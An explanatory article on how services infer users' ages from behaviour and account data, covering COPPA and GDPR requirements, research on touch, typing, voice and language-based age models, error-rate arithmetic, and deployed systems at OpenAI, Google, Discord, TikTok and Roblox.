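# Inferring a child's age from behaviour: what COPPA and the GDPR require of AI systems

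## The two laws and the ways a service learns a user's age

Age inference means estimating someone's age from behaviour and account data, without asking for a birth date or checking a document. Games, social networks, learning apps and chatbots can all do it because they already record what their users tap, type, watch and say (interaction data, or telemetry). When the user may be a child, the two most important laws are the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in Europe. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit, called the UK GDPR.

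Suppose a player is registered as 18 in a game, but a model running in the background estimates from two weeks of her play that she is probably nine. The company now needs to know what the law requires it to do. It could look for a parent and ask for consent, delete the data it holds, turn off personalised advertising, or wait for a more certain estimate. It also needs to know whether it was allowed to compute the estimate at all, because it collected the taps and messages of someone who is probably a child, and ran them through a model, before any parent knew.

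### COPPA

COPPA dates from 1998. Its core requirement, according to *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026), is that a commercial website or online service may collect personal information from a child under 13 only after notifying a parent and getting the parent's verifiable consent. Consent is verifiable if the operator (COPPA's word for whoever runs the service) gets it by a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. Congress left the detail to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which writes and enforces the COPPA Rule. The first version took effect in April 2000, and the FTC substantially revised it in 2013 and 2025.

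Besides requiring consent, the Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) lets parents find out what types of information an operator has collected from their child, have it deleted and stop any further collection. Operators must keep the information secure and have a working policy for getting rid of it. They also may not require a child to provide more information than is reasonably needed to take part in an activity.

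Whether an operator has these duties depends on the kind of service it runs. If a service is directed to children and children are its primary audience, the operator must treat every user as a child, even if it asks users their age. An adult who plays a counting game for preschoolers therefore gets the same protection as a four-year-old.

A mixed-audience service is directed to children, but they are not its primary audience. Its operator may sort visitors by age and apply COPPA only to those under 13. Before sorting them, it may not collect personal information from any visitor, with some narrow exceptions. The sorting must be neutral, so a form may not start at a birth year of 1990 or hint that older visitors get more features.

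A general-audience service is not directed to children. COPPA applies to its operator only once the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting a particular child's personal information, and then only for that child.

These categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The FTC considers all the circumstances, including a service's intended and actual audiences. A service is not child-directed merely because its content is suitable for children. However, one portion of a general-audience service can be child-directed, and the operator must then treat that portion separately. A large game with thousands of user-made worlds could plausibly contain all three categories.

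The 2025 amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The most important change for age inference is the new stand-alone definition of a mixed-audience service. It lets an operator sort visitors either by collecting age information or by "another means that is reasonably calculated, in light of available technology" to find out who is a child. A behavioural model could be such a means. Some commenters wanted the Federal Trade Commission to require extra checks wherever an operator relies on what visitors say about themselves. The Commission declined because it lacked the evidence to weigh the benefits against the burdens, but said it wanted to leave operators room to develop methods that do not depend on what visitors report.

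The definition of personal information now also includes biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise an individual. Parents can now consent to the data collection that a game or education app needs without also consenting to data sharing for targeted advertising, because disclosure to third parties requires separate verifiable consent unless it is integral to the service (Nordqvist, *US children's privacy rule separates ad data sharing from consent to use*, 2026). The FTC left its proposals on educational technology out of the final amendments to avoid conflicting with student-records rules that the Department of Education was planning, so learning apps in schools still work under the older guidance.

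### The GDPR and the UK GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers the personal data of people of any age. Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, which in the example is the game company. Before the company processes any personal data, it needs at least one of the six lawful bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests and rights do not override. Processing includes recording a tap, storing it, and computing a score from it.

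The GDPR's Recital 38 calls for specific protection for children because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights, particularly when their data is used for marketing or to create "personality or user profiles". A recital explains a regulation's purpose and guides how courts read it, but creates no duty by itself. Age inference is an awkward case because a model that identifies children in order to protect them does so by profiling every user, including the children.

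The GDPR's one hard age limit is in Article 8. As the law firm Bird & Bird explains, the article applies only where an online service relies on consent as its lawful basis. A company that relies on contract or legitimate interests is outside Article 8 but must still satisfy the rest of the regulation. The article's text, which GDPR.eu publishes as *Conditions applicable to child's consent in relation to information society services*, sets the default age at 16. Below that age, consent counts only if a parent gives or authorises it. Member states may lower the age, but not below 13.

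EU member states have set different ages for digital consent. GDPRWise, a compliance guide, lists 13 for Belgium and Sweden, 14 for Spain and Italy, 15 for France, and 16 for Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands.

The UK set the consent age at 13. Its amended text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now lets the Secretary of State change it by regulations to any age from 13 to 16, for all services or only for some. This power comes from a 2026 Act that also gave ministers wider powers over children's access to online services, as Reed Smith's *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* (2026) explains. The government has not yet changed the consent age. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), 54% of respondents to the full consultation wanted the age raised to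 16 and 12% wanted to keep it at 13, but ministers decided to see first what their planned ban on social media for under-16s achieves.

So a 14-year-old can consent for herself in Stockholm, Madrid and London but not in Paris or Berlin, and in the United States she is outside COPPA. For a company with an age model this is a practical nuisance. A model that separates adults from minors, which is what much current regulation asks for, cannot tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old, and that is the distinction on which COPPA and several national laws turn. (The nine-year-old in the example is below every one of these limits, which makes her the easy case.)

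Article 8 obliges the controller to make "reasonable efforts" to verify that a parent has given or authorised the consent, but it does not expressly oblige the controller to check whether the user is young enough to need parental consent. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, read the duty as covering both. It is hard to see how the article could work otherwise, since a controller that never checked ages would not know when to seek a parent's consent. They add that, under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the effort must be proportionate to the risk of the processing. Demanding an identity document for every low-risk service would normally be too much.

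### Four ways to learn an age

The umbrella term for all of this is age assurance, and it covers four methods.

In declaration, the oldest and cheapest method, the user types a birth date or ticks a box. Verification checks age against a document or a trusted record, such as a passport or a credit card account. Estimation uses a physical feature that the user presents for the purpose, nearly always a face in front of a camera. Inference uses data the service already has or can gather as the person uses it, so the service doesn't need to ask the user for anything.

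The sources use terminology inconsistently, which can mislead a reader about what a regulator has approved. The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 *COPPA* enforcement policy statement, which offers operators conditional relief when they collect data to determine age, uses "age verification" to cover verification, estimation and inference. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, lists seven methods that it considers capable of being highly effective for telling adults from children. One of them is "email-based age estimation", which looks at where else someone has used an email address and so is closer to inference in the sense used here. The list does not include behavioural inference, and Ofcom puts self-declaration on a separate list of methods that are not capable of being highly effective.

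In practice, services often use these methods in sequence. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), four of the nine social media services in its sample first ask users to declare an age and then run a model over their activity to check it. If the model is unsure, or the behaviour does not fit the stated age, as with our 18-year-old who plays like a nine-year-old, the service may ask for a face scan or a document.

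Unlike the other methods, inference also has no clear moment at which it happens. Ofcom counted over 69 million completed age checks across 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. It excluded inference because the models produce an estimate for each user, usually repeatedly, and these estimates would have dominated the total. A person whose age a model recalculates every few days probably does not know that it is being checked, as she would if she had to scan her face. This matters a good deal for laws that rely on notice and consent.

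### How often declared ages are false

Services would have little need for models that infer age if children declared their age truthfully. Interface's *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the services most popular with minors in the EU (Discord, Fortnite, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitch and YouTube) and found that all of them relied on the age users declared when opening an account. Reporters for BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'* opened accounts on several major platforms by stating an age over 18, without being asked for proof.

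The best-known figure comes from research that Ofcom ran in August 2024. Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves* reports that 22% of children aged 8 to 17 with a profile on at least one of the listed platforms had a profile age of 18 or over. Among those aged 8 to 15, it was 20%. Ofcom designed the research to estimate the minimum number of children with inflated ages. The 22% very likely understates the problem for COPPA, because it doesn't include a nine-year-old who gets past the age screen by claiming to be 13. There will be no newer figure on the same basis, since the official announcement for *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* cancels the release and describes the method as no longer feasible.

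Other surveys give quite different numbers. In France, the media regulator Arcom surveyed 2,000 people aged 11 to 17, and 62% admitted lying about their age to get onto social networks, according to Influencia's *44% des ados français de moins de 13 ans sont sur les* (2025). In the UK, the charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Of the children, 32% admitted bypassing an age check, and 13% had used a fake birth date to do it, according to figures that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites.

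The gap between 13% and 62% mostly reflects differences in the questions. Arcom's figure is about lying to join a social network, which most of its younger respondents could not join honestly. The Internet Matters figure is about one way of getting round an age check, and a child who typed a false birth year into a sign-up form at ten may not think of that as bypassing a check. Both figures depend on children admitting to a lie. None of these surveys measures the share of accounts with a declared age of 13 or more that belong to someone younger, which is the number a COPPA lawyer would want, but they do show that the share is not negligible.

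The gaming platform Roblox comes closer, because it can compare declared ages with checked ones. In January 2026 it began to require a face scan or identity document from anyone who wanted to chat. Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) reports that 45% of its 144 million daily users had completed a check by the end of that month. PPC Land's *Roblox's ad platform hits 90% completion rates* gives the breakdown of those users as 35% under 13, 38% aged 13 to 17 and 27% over 18. That is roughly 23 million checked daily users under 13. Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* acknowledges that the checked data show a younger user base than the self-reported data did, "as expected". The direction of the gap is what one would predict, but the exact split deserves some caution, because people who want to chat are not a random sample of players and face scans make errors too.

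Children can also get past stronger checks. Euronews (2026), citing the Internet Matters research, describes a 12-year-old who drew on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil and passed as 15 in a facial age estimate.

### Where the duties begin

In the game example, the company's position under COPPA depends on who the game is for or on what the company knows. If the game is aimed primarily at children, the score makes almost no legal difference, because the company should have treated this player as a child from her first session, whatever birth date she typed. If the game has a mixed audience, her declared age got her past the age screen, and the difficulty is whether a later score overrides it. If the game is for a general audience, the question is whether "probably nine" amounts to actual knowledge. Depending on the answer in those last two cases, the company owes the player either nothing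 under COPPA or the full set of duties at once, starting with notice to a parent.

The GDPR has no such threshold. The company was a controller from the first tap it recorded, and it needed a lawful basis for both the recording and the scoring, whatever the player's age. The requirements become stricter once the company learns that she is probably a child, and if it had been relying on her own consent, it may no longer have a lawful basis for what it was doing.

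A general-audience operator in the United States has some reason not to look too closely at its users' ages, because learning that a user is a child may trigger legal duties. In Europe the duties apply whether or not the company knows a user's age, but assessing age is itself data processing and needs its own legal basis. If the company relies on consent, it faces what Lueks and colleagues call a vicious circle, because it must already know the user's age to determine whether it needs a parent's permission to assess it.

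## How a model infers age from behaviour

### From a touch to an age band

When the player in the example drags a character across the screen, the game records an event when her finger touches down, at points along its path, and when it lifts off. Each event includes a position and a time, and often the pressure and contact area. A single event reveals almost nothing about her age, so an age model has to combine many of them.

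Nguyen, Roy and Memon (2018), in *Kid on The Phone! Toward Automatic Detection of Children on Mobile Devices*, built an early and fairly simple model of this kind. They converted each swipe into 22 numbers, called features, such as its length, its speed and how far it strayed from a straight line. An experimenter had labelled every recording as a child's or an adult's. They used these labels to train a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of features go with which label. The classifier gives each new swipe a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the user is to be a child. They averaged the scores of several swipes and placed the user in the age band "child" if the average was above a threshold.

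A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the user is a child only if the developers have checked that nine in ten of the service's own users with that score are children.

A model that infers age from behaviour needs training data labelled with users' ages. An experimenter knows how old the children in a study are, but a live service mostly has the ages its users declared. If nine-year-olds who registered as 18 are labelled as adults in the training data, the model learns to classify some nine-year-olds' play as adult. Ages from face scans or documents are better labels, but they cover only users who had a reason to get checked. Training on children's data also raises legal questions.

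Errors can also arise before the data reaches the classifier. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, sent children's voice recordings to a language model through a software library that garbled the audio. The model reported no problem, estimated the children's average age at 36.8 when it was 7.4, and described their voices as mature and resonant.

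### Touch and motion

Children have smaller fingers and weaker hands than adults, and their fine motor control is still developing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore expected children to touch a smaller area of the screen, swipe faster and straighter, and hold the phone less steadily. They gave 25 children aged 3 to 12 and 25 adults aged 24 to 66 the same model of phone and had them compare photos, play a gesture game and look for videos.

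The main measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random sample from a child above a random sample from an adult. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model reached at most 0.68 from a single tap and 0.83 from a single swipe. It reached 0.99 from eight swipes, and also from five seconds of readings from the phone's motion sensors. Contact area alone gave only about 0.6, so the model was using more than fingertip size.

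I would not read much into the 0.99.

Only six of the children were aged 9 to 12, and for them the model needed about 14 swipes. Nobody in the study was between 13 and 23. The researchers also did not say whether they excluded each person's swipes from the training data when testing on that person. If they did not, the model could have scored well by recognising individuals. Uzun, Bicakci and Uzunay (2015) had already pointed out this problem in *Could We Distinguish Child Users from Adults Using Keystroke Dynamics?* and kept each person's samples together.

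A much larger study gives a better idea of ordinary use. In *Learning Heuristically-selected and Neurally-guided Feature for Age Group Recognition*, Miao, Tian and colleagues (2023) collected data from 2,100 people, 700 of them under 18, who used whichever they liked of more than 50 apps on 14 phone models. Their system, AgeCare, had an equal error rate of 16.4%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a model misses members of a group as often as it wrongly includes others. When they ran the 2018 method on the same data, its equal error rate was 25.9%, compared with 2% or less after eight swipes in the original study.

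The comparison isn't exact, because AgeCare separated children, adults and people of 60 or over, and its figures average across the three groups. Still, a gap that large suggests that much of the original accuracy was specific to one phone and fifty people. AgeCare's equal error rate was also lower when people stood holding the phone (12.7%) than when it lay on a table (20.3%), where the motion sensors have little to record. The method is therefore likely to work less well for a learning app on a classroom tablet.

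Small studies continue to produce near-perfect results. *User Age Group Recognition on Smartphones and Tablets Using Gesture Swiping Features* (Al-Showarah and Salem, 2026) reports accuracy of up to 100% from swipes, but the 42 participants were all adults, either under 40 or at least 60.

### Typing rhythm

The two basic measurements of typing are how long each key stays down and how long the typist takes to reach the next one. Children generally type more slowly than adults, and their typing varies more from child to child.

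Uzun and colleagues had 50 children aged 10 to 14 and 50 adults type two short phrases, five times each. Their best classifier had an equal error rate of 8.8%. Using only the time people took to type the easier phrase gave 10.4%, so most of the signal came from typing speed, which depends on practice. Nineteen of the children but none of the adults had used a computer for less than a year. Such a model might considerably overestimate the age of a nine-year-old who has been messaging her friends since she was six.

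Real conversations are a harder test than copying text. In *Continuous Age Detection using Keystroke Dynamics*, Brekke and Bours (2024) recorded 70 adults and 46 Norwegian pupils of about 14 while they chatted with strangers. Their system starts with a neutral score of 50 and adjusts it as the person types, until the score crosses a threshold for "child" or "adult". When checking a claimed age group, it was about 80% accurate after an average of 180 keystrokes, or a few lines of chat. When it had no claim to check, it had a 75% true positive rate after about 20 keystrokes. Most of the children typed on phones or tablets, so the device may explain part of the difference between the groups.

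Brekke and Bours also note that their method records which keys people press as well as the timing, so anyone who holds the data can reconstruct the messages.

Moon, Huh and colleagues (2025) modelled how typing varies with age in *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability*, but their aims were digital health and detecting decline in older people.

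### Language and voice

People also reveal their age through what they write about. A user might mention homework due on Thursday or a parent who takes the phone away at nine. Such clues can take many messages to accumulate, and some are about someone other than the user. For example, a mother asking a chatbot to explain her son's fractions homework may use the same words he would.

In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a system that requires a language model to identify whom each clue is about before counting it. Strong evidence, such as the user's own school assignment, outranks weak evidence, such as an emotional tone. If there isn't enough evidence, the system outputs "not a minor", although the researchers stress that this does not establish that the user is an adult.

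The researchers tested their method on Chinese dialogues in which no speaker states an age or school stage. It improved F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by 6.4 percentage points over asking a model of the same family directly. The researchers had generated the dialogues from posts by people seeking help and from school and adult curricula, and they labelled the curriculum half according to the source curriculum. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can recover the label a dialogue was generated from, and real children are likely to be less consistent than the speakers in these dialogues.

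Young children often talk to a product instead of typing. Lueks and colleagues classify voice under age estimation. That fits a recording made for an age check, but working out age from what a child says during ordinary play is inference.

Stewart and colleagues tested three language models that process audio directly, using recordings of American children aged 5 to 11. The models wrongly classified the speaker as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview had both the lowest error rate, 2.5% with about 30 seconds of speech, and the highest, 42.5% with six seconds. Age estimates from transcripts were much less accurate than those from audio. Using transcripts of the longer recordings, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each classified more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13. Many voice products still give the language model only a transcript.

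OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026, and newer models may do better. The study also included no teenage or adult speakers, so it could not measure how often a model mistakes an older person for a child.

Its results on repetition probably apply more widely. In recordings with background noise, Gemini gave the wrong answer 6.1% of the time, but when asked 27 times about each child, it misclassified 68% of them at least once. Taking the majority of the 27 answers would have misclassified none. A service that averages many observations can thus be far more reliable than one that acts on the first score to cross a threshold. On six-second clips from another set of recordings, however, a majority vote would still have misclassified 12% to 38% of the children, because the models were wrong about them most of the time.

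### Play and learning performance

Games for small children can resemble developmental tests. In *ChildCI Framework*, Ruiz-Garcia, Tolosana and colleagues (2022) gave six such games to 438 children aged 18 months to 8 years. The children tapped moles, dragged a carrot to a rabbit, resized a rabbit with two fingers in two of the games, traced a spiral and coloured in a tree. The full set takes at most four and a half minutes. Most children could tap and drag by the age of two or three, but generally managed the two-finger gestures only at three to five.

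A classifier used these games to sort children who were not in its training data into three age bands: 1 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 to 8 years. It was 81% to 90% accurate with a single game and 93% accurate with all six. This is good evidence that play reveals age in early childhood, when abilities change quickly. The data included no older children or adults.

Later work with the same games shows how much children of the same age differ. Jimenez-Oviedo, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Digital Phenotyping for Early Cognitive-Motor Screening*, followed more than 940 children over several school years. Roughly a fifth of the four- to five-year-olds scored about the same as the weakest group of children under two. Until the age of about seven, around nine in ten children in the lowest group were still in it a year later. Repeating the measurement will therefore probably not correct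 a model that mistakes such a child for a younger one.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Link between Children's Cognitive Development and Touchscreen Interaction Patterns*, found that children's missed targets correlate about as strongly with motor skill and executive function (planning and self-control) as with age. They concluded that age is a good enough guide to how a child will use a touchscreen. Inferring age from touches is harder, because a clumsy ten-year-old and a typical eight-year-old can make the same errors.

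In a learning app, a model can also infer age from which exercises a user gets right, how quickly she answers, and what kinds of mistakes she makes. A few lessons may be enough to place her at a school level. But an adult learning to read a second language could look like a six-year-old, and a gifted eight-year-old could look like a teenager.

### Account history and time of day

A social network or chatbot can also use searches, uploads, friends' accounts and the times someone is online. Schoolchildren tend to be active at different times from people with jobs, and their friends are often about their own age. Some systems add outside data. Lueks and colleagues cite an Australian government-backed trial that considered electoral enrolment, school year and email history as possible sources.

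Evidence from a user's routine takes the longest to gather. A model may need weeks to tell a school holiday from a job with late shifts. Lueks and colleagues point out that inference therefore does not work on a new account, and that this may encourage people to open a series of short-lived ones. An established history is difficult to fake, and a sudden change in it can reveal that a younger person has taken over an older person's account.

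They found no clear data on how effective age inference is, and they rate the assurance it provides as low. They consider it more useful for triggering a stronger check than for deciding a user's age.

### Telling 12 from 13

Most of these experiments separate children from adults, which is much easier than finding the line on which COPPA depends.

| Study | Young people | Compared with | Where 12 and 13 fall |
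|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3–12 | Adults 24–66 | 12 is a child; no 13-year-olds |
| Uzun and colleagues | 10–14 | Adults 18–49 | Both are children |
| Miao and colleagues | 3–17 | Adults 18–59 and people 60+ | Both are children |
| Brekke and Bours | About 14 | Adults 18–62 | Neither age included |
| Zhang and colleagues | Under 18 | 18 and over | Both are minors |
| Stewart and colleagues | 5–11 | No older group | Neither age included |
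| Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues | 18 months–8 years | One another | Neither age included |

*Reaching Motion Characterization Across Childhood via Augmented Reality Games* (2025) describes a neural network that predicted the ages of players between 6 and 17 from their arm movements, with a root-mean-square error of 2.77 years. If its errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, it would put a child of twelve and a half at 13 or over about 43% of the time. The network confused 11- to 13-year-olds, whom the study describes as a transitional group, with younger and older players about equally often.

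Other research on development suggests that more data may not solve this. *Fitts' law-based identification of motor development stages for the upper limb* compared how fast and accurately people point at targets. Adolescents were slower than adults, but their error rates did not differ significantly, so error rate, one of the clearest signs of childhood, no longer distinguished the two groups. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (2024) notes that general age trends explain young children's behaviour well, but experience and individual differences matter more as children grow up.

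Language and account data might indicate age better than swipes do, since a message can mention a thirteenth birthday. Even a child's school grade often doesn't show whether they are under 13, because many US seventh-graders turn 13 during the school year.

A model that finds 80% of under-13s (its recall) may find nearly all the seven-year-olds and only half of the twelve-year-olds. If the children on a general-audience service are mostly 11 and 12, the model's recall there will be lower than in a test with children of all ages.

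### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 3% of them belong to children under 13. It runs a model that flags 80% of the children (its recall) and 2% of everyone else (its false positive rate).

The model flags 24,000 of the 30,000 children and misses 6,000. It also flags 19,400 of the 970,000 other users, so its precision is about 55% (24,000 correct flags out of 43,400). Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because the model classifies about 97% of all accounts correctly, and a model that never flagged anyone would do about as well.

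If $p$ is the share of children, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

Precision depends heavily on the share of children among users, or base rate. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 96% on a service where 35% of users are under 13, as among Roblox's age-checked daily users in January 2026, and about 98% on a test set that is half children. A developer who measures precision on a balanced test set can therefore greatly overestimate the model's precision on a service with few children.

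Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below is based on two assumed bell curves of equal width, one for children's scores and one for everyone else's, positioned to match the model's performance in the example. Real scores rarely follow such regular curves, but the pattern in the table is typical.

| False positive rate | Recall | Children flagged | Others flagged | Children missed | Precision |
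|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42% | 12,700 | 970 | 17,300 | 93% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 18,800 | 4,850 | 11,200 | 79% |
| 2% | 80% | 24,000 | 19,400 | 6,000 | 55% |
| 5% | 89% | 26,800 | 48,500 | 3,200 | 36% |

The best row depends on what happens to a flagged user. Turning off personalised advertising for 48,500 teenagers and adults does them little harm, but deleting their accounts would be harmful. Miao and colleagues say they may accept lower recall to restrict fewer adults by mistake, and they would let any adult restricted by mistake lift the restriction with a password.

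The model in this example is also fairly accurate. Its equal error rate would be about 7%, less than half of AgeCare's 16.4%. A model with AgeCare's rate, set at the threshold where its two error rates are equal, would flag about 25,000 children and 159,000 other people, for a precision of about 14%.

When a model gives no answer, the service has to decide how to treat the user. In Stewart and colleagues' study, GPT-4o Audio Preview often declined to judge the six-second clips, and 42.5% of the answers it did give were wrong. Counting every non-answer as "child" lowers the error rate to 14.7%, and counting it as "adult" raises it to 80.1%, although the model's ability to recognise children is the same in both cases.

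The same researchers tried treating a speaker as over 13 only if a yes-or-no answer and a separate age estimate both indicated it. This brought the error rate for audio below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. The rule would presumably also treat more people over 13 as younger, but the recordings included no one over 13.

### What laboratory results leave open

Small samples cannot establish the low error rates that a large service needs. The 2018 phone study included 25 adults. Even if a model made no mistakes on that many adults, its true false positive rate could be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean more than 100,000 wrong flags on the service with a million accounts. If a model made no mistakes on six older children, it could still miss up to 39% of older children at the same confidence level.

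The studies also usually use uniform equipment. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their model on other devices or on people who were walking. The ChildCI data come from one school in Madrid, and the follow-up study used a single tablet model. On a real service, a model could mistake an adult's touch on a cheap or cracked screen for a child's.

Study participants also have no reason to deceive the model. When Uzun and colleagues asked 20 adults to type like primary school pupils, even their best classifier mistook 28% of the imitations for a child's typing. They thought children were less likely to pass for adults, because a child who is already typing as well as she can has little room to improve. But she can try to mislead the model by handing the phone to an older brother for the first ten minutes.

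Sharing a device or account can make age estimates wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. Nguyen and colleagues designed their model for a phone that passes between a parent and a child, so it estimates who is holding the phone at that moment. A service that averages two weeks of activity produces a single estimate for everyone who uses the account. If a father plays in the evenings and his daughter plays after school, the service may estimate a teenager's age, which is wrong for both of them. Scoring each session separately would help, if the sessions are long enough.

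Disability is perhaps the most serious gap. Uzun and colleagues recruited only people without orthopaedic problems that might affect their typing. Nguyen and colleagues did not study people with physical impairments and suggest not activating the model on their phones, but a service that has only telemetry about its users may be unable to identify which of them have impairments. A model might classify a 15-year-old with a motor impairment as an eight-year-old in every session, and more data would only increase its confidence in the error. A ten-year-old who controls a tablet with a switch or by voice produces hardly any of the touches such a model relies on.

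## What deployed age inference systems do

Commercial services run age inference on far more people than any of these studies did, but they publish much less about how well it works. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements and help pages. The main exception is the *Annex* on profiling for age assurance that the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), released in December 2025. The ICO asked six unnamed organisations how they use profiling to work out users' ages. Two said they do not use it, and four described their systems.

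### ChatGPT

OpenAI began adding age prediction to the consumer versions of ChatGPT in January 2026. The model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. Conversations about homework can presumably count towards the estimate, though OpenAI does not explain how the model identifies topics or how much weight it gives them.

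The stated age is only one input, so the model's prediction can override it. Predictions also change over time, so OpenAI may move a user's account to the teenage version after she has used the adult one for months. She keeps the account and receives an email and a prompt to verify her age. If she is an adult, she can reverse the change with a selfie or an identity document, which an outside company, Persona, checks. OpenAI then stops predicting her age. A user who objects to the prediction can use Persona's check, if it is available for her account, or email OpenAI.

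Since August 2026 the teenage version has been a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the model estimates that they are under 18. The worldwide rollout began on 18 August, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that OpenAI expected to finish it within two weeks.

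When age inference flags an account, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay and content that promotes extreme dieting. It should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. It reminds users to take breaks, and it may encourage someone who wants a quick homework answer to work through the problem. OpenAI shows no advertisements in flagged accounts. The flag does not link a child's account to a parent's, so parents can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations only if the family has linked the accounts itself.

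It is unclear which EU countries the model runs in. In January OpenAI promised a European rollout "in the coming weeks". On its help page, OpenAI now also exempts verified users in Italy from age prediction, which implies that the model runs there, but the page names no other EU country.

### Which signals the models use

Google began introducing a similar model in the United States in the summer of 2025, starting with a small group of users. Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025) gives, as examples of the model's signals, the types of information a person has searched for and the categories of videos they have watched on YouTube. 9to5Google's *Google starts rolling out ML-powered age estimation in the US* adds the age of the account and notes that the model works regardless of the birthday the user gave.

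Discord, a chat service popular with people who play games, states that its model does not use the content of messages. The model relies on patterns of behaviour and on account signals, such as how long an account has existed and which kinds of servers (Discord's word for communities) the user has joined. TikTok's *Updates to how we enforce age appropriate experiences in Europe* (2026) lists profile information, published videos and other behaviour on the platform as inputs to the model TikTok introduced in Europe in early 2026.

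The four services in the ICO's review use similar data, including location, viewing history, searches and friends. They generally profile all signed-in users, and sometimes visitors who have not signed in. Because the data includes a user's friends, an estimate of one child's age may use information about her classmates.

### How Roblox combines its signals

Roblox's *Beyond the Selfie* (2026) gives the fullest technical account of a working system. Roblox estimates a player's age from a face scan when the player wants to chat. A behavioural model then runs in the background to find accounts whose behaviour no longer fits the estimated age, for instance because a teenager has given her account to a younger brother.

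Roblox's system uses five groups of signals: whom a player connects with, what and when she plays, how she uses the account, how her language varies with context, and a general summary of her habits. Roblox's recommendations team helps build the summary, because the data that predict which game a player will choose next can also help predict her age. A service that personalises its content may therefore already hold most of the data an age model needs.

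Roblox uses a separate model for each type of data. Decision trees process the counts and averages, and a multilingual language model processes the text. Each model produces a probability for every age band, and a final model combines these into one estimate. This design lets Roblox replace one component without rebuilding the rest, and trace which signals caused an estimate to change. Roblox repeats the process daily, using close to two billion account-level records. Where possible, it stores the features it has computed instead of the full activity history.

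Roblox trains the system on nearly 30 million age labels, mainly from users who completed a strong age check. Because these users differ from other players, Roblox gives more weight to those who resemble groups that rarely complete a check. If players who never chat made up 10% of all players but only 2% of the labelled ones, each labelled player who never chats would count five times. The population figures come from surveys, so the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the surveys.

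### Waiting for a result, and acting without one

In their documents, the companies rarely state how long a model needs to estimate a user's age. The ICO found that where services used the estimate to tailor what users see, the shortest time a model took to assign an age was 4.2 days. Some models had no maximum time. A child who registers as 18 on a Monday morning could therefore be treated as an adult until Friday, even if the model then estimates her age correctly.

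Services differ in what they do in the meantime, or when the evidence remains inconclusive. Most of those in the ICO's review fall back on the age the user declared, and one treats the user as under 18. Falling back on the declared age is an odd choice for a system meant to check it, because a nine-year-old who claimed to be older is still treated as older until there is enough evidence to infer otherwise.

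OpenAI applies teenage protections when it is not confident that a user is an adult. Google's practice seems to differ by region. In the United States, it adds protections once its model estimates that a user may be under 18. *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe* (Kroeber-Riel, 2025) explains that in Europe, where Google has used age models since 2020, it runs the model when a user declares an age of 18 or more and keeps basic protections on until it is confident that the user is an adult. A new account with almost no history would therefore start with protections in Europe, but perhaps not in the United States.

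Discord uses its age inference model to identify adults. Everyone starts with teenage settings. Users whom the model places in the adult group with high confidence get access to adult features, and anyone else who wants those features has to confirm their age by another method. In the UK, Discord does not use the model to assign age groups and instead asks users to confirm that they are adults. This is consistent with Ofcom's list of highly effective methods, which does not include behavioural inference.

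### Changing settings and closing accounts

Most of these systems change a user's settings automatically. In the United States, Google turns off personalised advertising, disables location history in Maps, limits repetitive video recommendations and blocks adult apps, then emails the user. An adult whom the model misclassifies as a minor can undo these changes by proving their age.

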